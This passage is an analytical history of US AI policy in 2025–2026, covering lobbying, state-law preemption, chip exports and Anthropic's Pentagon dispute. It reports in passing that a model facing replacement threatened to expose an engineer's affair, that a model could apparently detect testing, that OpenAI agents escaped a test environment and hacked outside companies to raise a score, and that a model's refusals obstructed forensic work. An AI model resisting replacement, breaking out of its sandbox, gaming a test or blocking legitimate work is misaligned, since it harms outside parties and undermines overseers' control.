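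Another of Google's requests resurfaced in that framework. Google had argued in 2025 that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models. The Action Plan did not adopt this, apart from ordering a review of the Federal Trade Commission's earlier theories of liability. Eight months later the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct, which a count of adopted requests ending in July 2025 would not include.

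The White House also had priorities that none of the three letters raised. It told officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guidance on AI risk, and it wanted agencies to buy only from developers whose models were free from "top-down ideological bias."

### Altman's return to the Senate

On 8 May 2025, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, his first appearance before Congress since 2023. His "number one" recommendation in 2023 had been to create a licensing agency, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*. Fortune described the senators at the 2025 hearing as "largely friendly and deferential."

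Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, spoke first. He said America had to beat China and praised the light regulation of the early internet. He then complained that many in the AI industry had "foolishly" supported rules like Biden's, according to the official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025). Altman said in his opening statement that Cruz's remarks had inspired him.

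Cruz later asked how harmful it would be to copy the European Union and create a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman said, "I think that would be disastrous." Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) compared this answer with his earlier support for licensing.

The two positions are hard to reconcile. If a developer needs a licence before it can release a model, the government is approving the model in advance. Cruz's question was loaded, and Altman's 2023 proposal covered only the most powerful systems, but Altman did not say that a narrow licence was different from what Cruz described.

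Altman was also the least enthusiastic of the four witnesses about technical standards. When asked whether the country needed NIST to set them, the other three said yes, while he said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful."

Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether self-regulation was enough for now. Altman said no, and then gave his explanation for the change:

- Some policy was good, but it could easily go too far.
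- As he had "learned more about how the world works", he had become more afraid of that happening and having "really bad consequences."

Altman did not say what he had learned, or which rule had gone too far. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes." OpenAI had more to lose from a delay than in 2023. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had also shifted. He had endorsed licensing before a Senate subcommittee in September 2023, but at this hearing he agreed with Altman and warned against "preapproval requirements."

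Schatz asked Altman whether OpenAI still maintained the voluntary commitments it had made to Biden. In written answers after the hearing, OpenAI neither renounced nor reaffirmed them, saying only that it "continues to prioritize" safe, secure and transparent AI. But when Schatz asked the same about commitments made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, OpenAI said that it "remains committed to fulfilling" them.

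OpenAI still supported voluntary testing in September 2026, when Altman told Axios that the administration had reviewed the company's Astra model before release (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). He said the process was voluntary, but "we of course did it." He expected close work with government safety institutes to become more important as models improved. By then OpenAI was giving the government the cooperation it had offered in March 2025, but it had not received the preemption it wanted in return.

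### The fight over state AI laws

The companies' best chance of preemption came in May 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's main tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill on 22 May. OpenAI and Google had asked for narrower preemption, covering frontier models, but the ban applied to most state AI laws. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a similar moratorium in 2024.

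Dario Amodei criticized the ban in *The New York Times* on 5 June. He began with an experiment in which Anthropic's own model, facing replacement, threatened to expose an engineer's affair. The engineer and the affair were fictional, but the model had not been told that. Amodei called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument" because AI was changing too fast for anyone to know what rules it would need in ten years. He argued that without a federal law, the ban would leave the country with neither state protection nor national policy.

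Amodei instead proposed a federal transparency standard that would require developers of the most powerful models to publish how they test for serious dangers and what they do about them. He was willing to let federal law preempt state laws, provided that Congress passed such a standard first.

In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the ban so that states would risk losing federal broadband money if they regulated AI. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for artists' voices and likenesses, but abandoned it a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

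Opposition to the ban was less complete than the vote suggests, because once Blackburn's compromise collapsed, the ban's supporters could see they would lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Amodei's essay gave opponents a prominent ally in the industry, but 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also written to Congress against the ban. Blackburn's stated concerns were children and Tennessee's musicians, not blackmail by AI models.

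The administration kept trying to limit state AI laws. Three weeks after the vote, it threatened in the Action Plan to withhold funding, though in the same passage it promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. The same day, Anthropic repeated its opposition to a moratorium. In November Trump called for a single federal standard, and Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill. They gave up in early December because they lacked the votes.

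On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some broadband funding. It also directed Trump's advisers to draft a bill for Congress. The order could not cancel a state law by itself, as OpenAI had recognised in a footnote nine months earlier.

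In the resulting framework of March 2026, the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and would still control where data centres go and how state governments use AI. The White House also asked Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules. The framework was close to what OpenAI and Google had wanted, but it lacked the federal transparency requirement that Amodei had set as his condition.

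In 2025, Google told the White House that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models. By June 2026, when it published *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, it had become more willing to accept regulation. Google still wanted the federal government to lead on frontier AI, but said it had supported some state laws. It proposed an industry-funded regulator, overseen by a federal agency, that would check developers' safety practices before they released frontier models.

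Congress had not enacted the White House framework by July 2026. Unless it does, the administration has to challenge state laws in court one at a time or pressure states through their funding. The later account of lobbying and campaigns covers the laws that California and New York passed in the meantime and the super PACs that fought over them.

### Huang and Amodei on selling chips to China

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Amodei each told the administration that his own preferred policy would keep America ahead of China. Huang wanted to sell chips to China, and in May 2025 he called export controls a failure. He argued that they had pushed Chinese customers towards Huawei, given Chinese chip-makers a protected market, and cost Nvidia money it could have spent on research. He also said America would keep its influence over the world's developers if they built on American chips.

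Amodei thought China's shortage of advanced chips was America's main advantage. In a March letter, Anthropic asked the government to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market that complied with earlier export controls. Anthropic also asked for a lower limit on how many chips some countries could buy without review, because it thought smugglers could exploit the existing limit of 1,700 Nvidia H100s, worth about $40 million.

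The technical dispute was about what the H20 was good for. It is much slower than the H100 at the calculations used to train a model from scratch, but it has high *memory bandwidth*, the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of its memory. Running a finished model depends heavily on this speed. Newer "reasoning" models generate a lot of text before they answer, and developers also train them on text the models have generated. Anthropic argued that this made the H20 more valuable than its raw speed suggested. It said that no Chinese-made chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth and that Huawei struggled to produce enough chips. Chinese companies were improving, as Huang said, but Anthropic argued that American sales would not stop Beijing from pursuing self-reliance.

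In April 2025 the administration began requiring an export licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, and Nvidia announced a charge of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and commitments. Anthropic had requested the licence requirement a month earlier, but officials had reportedly been discussing it since January. In May the administration said it would scrap Biden's "diffusion rule", which had sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. Anthropic had wanted the rule tightened, while OpenAI had wanted it loosened and Google and Microsoft had criticised it.

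Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government would grant licences to sell the H20 in China. The timing suggests that Huang persuaded the president, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. In August Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

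Anthropic objected to the reversal in its response to the Action Plan, quoting the plan's own statement that denying adversaries advanced computing was a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security." The administration still allowed the sales. In December 2025, Trump said he would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a 25% cut.

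Huang had the better access to Trump and won the larger policy changes in 2025, but they did not secure the Chinese market for Nvidia, because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20. By November 2026, Nvidia was forecasting no data-centre computing revenue from China.

The US then tightened its policy again, this time on remote access to chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. The rule is closer to Amodei's position than to Huang's. Anthropic's 2025 letter had proposed conditions on large data centres in countries with a high risk of smuggling, which is a different problem from renting computing power remotely.

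### OpenAI's "backstop"

OpenAI's own difficulty with the White House in 2025 began when its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, mentioned a federal "backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen," at a *Wall Street Journal* event on 5 November. She was describing how the company would pay for its data centres, through a mix of banks, private investors and perhaps government. With a federal guarantee, taxpayers would cover lenders' losses if a borrower could not pay, so lenders would accept lower interest rates.

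OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, and its revenue was a small fraction of that. To many listeners, Friar seemed to be asking for a bailout in advance. That evening she wrote that the word "backstop" had muddied her point and that OpenAI was not seeking one.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, responded the next day. "There will be no federal bailout for AI," he wrote, adding that if one frontier company failed, others would take its place. He also said he did not think anyone had asked for a bailout. Altman wrote the same day that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centres. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for building chip factories in the United States.

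OpenAI's earlier letters complicate this denial. In March the company had supported tax credits, loans, and "government offtake and guarantees" (offtake is a promise to buy what a project produces) to ensure that enough money flowed into AI infrastructure. It attributed these ideas to the administration and was discussing the whole industry. On 27 October, nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI (2025) wrote to the White House science office again, praising the Action Plan and setting out priorities for 2026. It asked the government to extend a chip-factory tax credit to AI data centres and to offer manufacturers loans or loan guarantees.

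Altman could fairly distinguish a guarantee for a factory making electrical equipment from one for OpenAI's debts, but the company had been asking for federal help with the cost of AI infrastructure for months without causing a scandal. Friar's remark drew attention because she said it aloud to investors and used a word people associate with bank rescues. OpenAI withdrew the word and the idea of a guarantee for itself, but continued to support the wider tax credit.

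### Sacks, Clark and the charge of fear-mongering

Three weeks before the backstop episode, Sacks had attacked Anthropic. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company and its head of policy, published an essay on 13 October 2025 called *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He compared himself to a child frightened by shapes in a dark bedroom, but wrote that with AI, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature" instead of clothes on a chair. He pointed to signs that Anthropic's newest model could detect when researchers were testing it, and to the growing use of AI to build its successors. He called for companies to share more information and listen to the public's worries, but did not argue for a particular bill.

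Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

Sacks had some grounds for suspicion. Anthropic had fought the moratorium that the administration wanted, endorsed California's frontier AI bill in September, and hired several former Biden officials. Strict rules can also favour large companies over start-ups, as Marcus had warned the Senate in 2023. Sacks thought a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies while Chinese companies raced ahead, as OpenAI had argued in March.

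Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing. Amodei answered at more length on 21 October, saying that Anthropic agreed with the administration on most AI policy, had praised the Action Plan, and held a Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million. He wrote that the company preferred a federal standard to state laws but would not wait indefinitely for one. He added that the California bill exempted developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that harming start-ups would make no business sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

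The exemption is a good answer to the claim about start-ups, at least for that bill. Sacks's claim about the states is also hard to reconcile with the dates, since OpenAI had counted 781 state AI bills six months before Anthropic endorsed California's. Most of those bills were unrelated to the dangers Clark described. Amodei's answer is weaker on whether Anthropic would gain from regulation, because a rule can spare small companies and still favour one large developer over another. The research on regulatory capture, discussed later, is more relevant to that question.

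When reporters suggested that the administration was targeting Anthropic, Sacks denied it. He pointed out that the government had recently approved Claude for purchase by all of its branches.

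## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026

Four months after Sacks denied that the administration was targeting Anthropic, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. The cause was a disagreement over two restrictions in a military contract. Because Anthropic sued, some of the private emails and some of the government's internal reasoning are public, which is rare for an appeal of this kind.

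### The two restrictions

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under looser terms than ordinary customers get, which allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical way to block a prohibited use.

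In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, discussed putting Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include "any lawful use" language.

Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, exchanged emails and draft wording from December to early March. Lin found the emails consistently respectful. Meanwhile, the dispute was becoming public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies, and newspapers, citing unnamed sources, reported both sides' positions.

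### From the deadline to the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rule, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

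Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. He also called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other Claude as essential to it.

Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, he called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and told all agencies to stop using its technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that included Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells cloud computing to the Pentagon.

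The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo on the risk on 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. The letter was much narrower in scope than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it left the vast majority of customers unaffected. On the morning the letter arrived, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

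### OpenAI's agreement, the employees' letter and the leaked memo

Just before the deadline, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to refuse the same two uses and argued that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that the others would give in.

Sam Altman had said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits. On the night of 27 February, he announced an agreement to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The agreement allowed all lawful purposes, and its clause on autonomous weapons applied only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. After users and staff complained, OpenAI added a term on 2 March prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy." The letter did not produce a joint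 refusal, though it may have contributed to OpenAI's amendment. Elon Musk's xAI also accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

In a memo to employees on 27 February, Amodei was angrier than in his public statement. He called OpenAI's promised safeguards "safety theater" and said much of the messaging from OpenAI and the Pentagon was "straight up lies." He thought the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. The Information, a technology news site, published the memo on 4 March. Amodei apologised the next day for its tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

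Government lawyers later cited the memo as a reason to distrust Anthropic. Hegseth had signed the designation a day before the memo leaked, so the memo cannot have caused it. Michael had described a deal as very close, but the emails in the court record stop on the day of the leak. The designation letter arrived that same day, so it is hard to say whether the leak or the letter ended the talks.

### Who should decide how the military uses a model

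The Pentagon argued that voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces within limits set by Congress and the courts, and that a company's terms of service should not add further limits. It also argued that once soldiers depend on a model, a supplier that can refuse permission has some control over operations. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon call them in real time when it needed an exception. The Pentagon also considered the restrictions unnecessary because law and military policy already covered both uses.

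If all of that is right, the Pentagon should buy from another company, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic is a security risk. To call Anthropic a security risk, the Pentagon also needed the premise that a company with strong objections might secretly alter its model to enforce them. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the designation on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, stressing the uncertainty commanders face when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

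Anthropic agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said it had never objected to a particular operation. Its two restrictions rested on different grounds:

- On autonomous weapons, it argued from its knowledge of the product. It had trained and tested Claude and did not believe the model could reliably carry out lethal attacks by itself.
- On surveillance, it argued that the law was out of date. AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways that legislators did not foresee, so a promise to stay within the law protects people less than it used to.

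It then argued that a seller may decline terms it finds wrong, just as a buyer may go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

The reliability argument is hard to dismiss because a developer usually knows its model's weaknesses better than the customer does, but it weakens as models improve. The surveillance argument is more awkward for Anthropic because it has a company and its unelected chief executive, Dario Amodei, setting limits that Congress has not set.

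If the Pentagon could not lawfully do either thing, it should have lost little by agreeing not to do them. Requiring uses to be lawful is also a weak limit on autonomous weapons, because the main American rule on them is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had made two designations, each under a different law, as the company explained in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

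| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on Pentagon purchases for national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate a product |
| Early ruling | Blocked the ban and the designation on 26 March | Left the designation in force on 8 April |
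| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, 25 September |

The California case depended partly on how Claude works. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not, because a deployed Claude model is static, Anthropic cannot access it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. By 24 March, Michael was instead concerned that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

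Lin found no evidence that it planned to. She noted that the government now conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a chance to respond, and misused the procurement law. She rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and said the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

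The judges in Washington gave the Pentagon much more latitude. In April they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They still accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported, and sped up the case.

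In the September ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The ruling allowed the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar its use in defence work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

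The two courts disagreed partly because the 2018 law has broader wording and partly because they differed in their willingness to second-guess the military. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association, also objected, warning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors less certain of what could get them excluded.

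Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse expected the full court to take the case because the full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

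### What going public gained and cost

Anthropic objected to the Pentagon's demand that suppliers allow all lawful uses of their AI, but failed to change it. The Pentagon found other suppliers who accepted the demand.

The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies started cutting off Claude within days of Trump's post. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It had a reason to estimate high, because it needed to prove harm in court. Lin's injunction blocked the broadest measures after a month, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing that spring.

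The refusal was popular with at least some consumers. Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps on 28 February, the day after the ban, though Anthropic had also advertised during the Super Bowl that month. In court, Anthropic's supporters were unusually mixed. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists outside briefs for the company from employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and a taxpayers' group. The only outside brief it lists for the Pentagon came from Thayer.

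The effect on Anthropic's own staff is harder to judge because it depends on what they would have done if Amodei had conceded. The company said giving up the two limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded, and employees who had joined for that purpose might have left.

Lin concluded that Anthropic was punished because the dispute had become public. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, but no one at the Pentagon recorded a supply chain concern until after the dispute reached the press. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

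It is weaker evidence about Amodei's statement of 26 February. Two days earlier, Hegseth had already threatened nearly everything that followed, and he had demanded that Anthropic accept the contract, not that it keep quiet. Anthropic might well have received the same designation if it had refused silently. The government argued this in court, but Lin did not think it had proved the point. The Washington court found no violation of the Constitution in the case before it. The earlier essay, interviews and press reports may have hardened Hegseth's attitude before the meeting, but by 26 February Amodei probably had little left to lose by speaking.

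### Relations up to September 2026

The government still wanted Anthropic's models. On 17 April, seven weeks after the ban, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. The officials were interested in Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. The Pentagon, however, reaffirmed its designation on 3 June, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026).

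A second dispute, with the Commerce Department, began that month. Reuters reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had ordered Anthropic to stop exporting its Mythos and Fable models because officials feared that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could get them. Trump then met Amodei at the G7 summit in France and said he no longer considered the company a national security threat (The Next Web, *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*). The government relaxed the export controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

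On 1 September Axios asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei. Lutnick answered about the company: "We trust Anthropic. They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), which includes the interview, credits much of the improvement in relations to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who had spoken with Lutnick several times. The next day Lutnick introduced Brown to a room of G20 ministers, and Brown praised a post by Trump in favour of data centres. Anthropic had changed both who spoke for it and what they spoke about. Lutnick was describing a relationship that also included the export dispute, so his remark does not show that Anthropic had conceded anything to the Pentagon.

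On 3 September, Michael wrote on social media that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and its suppliers, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Says Its Anthropic Ban Is On, Despite Lutnick Remarks* (2026). Later that month, Amodei faced new attacks in the debate over slowing AI development. The Washington court upheld the designation on 25 September, and four days later Amodei attended the launch of the Accord at the White House.

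## Showing officials a dangerous capability

Dario Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that AI might soon help people build biological weapons, but the senators had only his forecast to consider. In 2026, companies began to show officials evidence of things AI models had already done. Anthropic had a model that could find ways to break into widely used software. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during a test. Later that year, both companies found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects the internet.

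### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. The company had found that the model could discover and exploit security flaws better than nearly all human experts. The model had already uncovered thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026).

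Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. This programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, according to Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations.

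The company also briefed the American and British governments, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, and published a 244-page account of the model's tests and risks. Piracy Monitor's *AI Platforms* quotes Anthropic as saying it was discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials. Anthropic added that such capabilities were another reason for America and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI.

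Anthropic was briefing the government while the two were fighting in court. The model probably did more to get Amodei his White House meeting on 17 April than any argument the company had made about its contract.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. Agencies were to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack and defend computers. The NSA's director would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

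The order also told agencies to design a process for those models within 60 days:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
2. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer then choose together which partners get the model early.

Developers can refuse all of this. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It also set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate how software flaws are found and fixes are distributed.

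The early release to trusted partners closely resembles Project Glasswing, with a government review added beforehand. The order's scope also suggests that Mythos influenced it. Anthropic had warned about biological weapons since 2023, but the order's tests cover only cyber capabilities, the kind Mythos had demonstrated.

The idea of voluntary testing predated the order. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements that gave NIST, the federal standards agency, access to major models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order put security agencies in charge and left NIST with a consulting role.

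The Research Service also warned that major developers might decline to take part, that the NSA might define covered models too narrowly, and that 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. The order provided no new money. Three days after signing it, Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The administration evidently saw the new capabilities as useful as well as dangerous.

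### What Amodei asked for

Later in June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos "proves beyond doubt" that AI models are now tools of global strategic consequence. Anthropic had previously focused on transparency laws because it thought that rules written too early would miss the real dangers. In 2025 it had wanted compulsory testing only if evidence showed critical risks, and Amodei now thought there was such evidence.

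He compared frontier models to aircraft, which regulators can ground for failing safety tests. The table compares his proposal with the order.

| | Executive Order 14409 | Amodei's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Voluntary | Compulsory for models above a threshold of computing power |
| Who tests | Federal agencies, with the NSA deciding which models qualify | A federal agency, or private testers that the government authorises |
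| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three |
| Power to stop a release | None | The government could block or reverse a release |
| Protection of model weights | No duty on developers | Compulsory security standards |
| Reports of safety incidents | No duty on developers | Prompt reports in the four areas |

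Amodei's essay came after the order, so the order was not a rejection of these requests. He thanked the administration for moving "incrementally" towards a greater role for government and said Anthropic's proposal went further. His main request needs an act of Congress, and Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay.

Amodei also wanted to limit the blocking power to the four dangers and protect it from "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions." He had good reason to ask, given how the president had treated his company in February.

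### The government restricts two models anyway

On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed an order that ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The suspension covered the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours, according to a letter from five Democratic senators published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026).

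Officials did not disclose the security concern at first. The senators wrote that it was later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic restored some trusted partners' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the government lifted the controls four days later. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration.

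The Commerce Department had used export law to do roughly what Amodei wanted the government to have the power to do, but without the outside assessment or protections he had called for. Anthropic had spent two months telling officials that its models could threaten critical infrastructure. Officials who believed this had a reason to keep the models away from foreigners, so the demonstration may have contributed to the shutdown as well as to the order.

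### OpenAI's agents break into other companies

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, and Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, and nobody had told them to attack anyone.

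Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its own training. He then began talking about pacing AI development, as did many of the employees who signed a petition that summer. In late August, OpenAI published a report saying it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The five senators wrote to the administration on 3 August, 13 days after the disclosure. They called the break-in "a dramatic example" of the risks and said the government "cannot be passive". But they spent most of the letter criticising the June restrictions on model access, which they considered opaque and unpredictable.

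In their nine questions, the senators asked which laws the administration was relying on, which officials made the decisions, and how a company could contest a decision. None of the questions was about how OpenAI's agents had escaped or what the company should do differently. The senators also urged the administration to work with Congress on a permanent framework for evaluating frontier models.

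The senators worried that customers who could not count on American models would switch to Chinese ones. One of the companies that OpenAI's agents had attacked, for example, used a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because an American model's refusals got in the way of the forensic work. The senators could therefore use the same incident to argue both for tighter control of AI and for fewer sudden restrictions on it.

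On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had already written in June that "the timeline is not years, it is months." NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* noted that their statement named no AI company. The open letter came too late to have persuaded those agencies, but the earlier private briefings on Mythos may have done so.

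By September, staged release was becoming normal. OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest features, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### The weaknesses in cryptography

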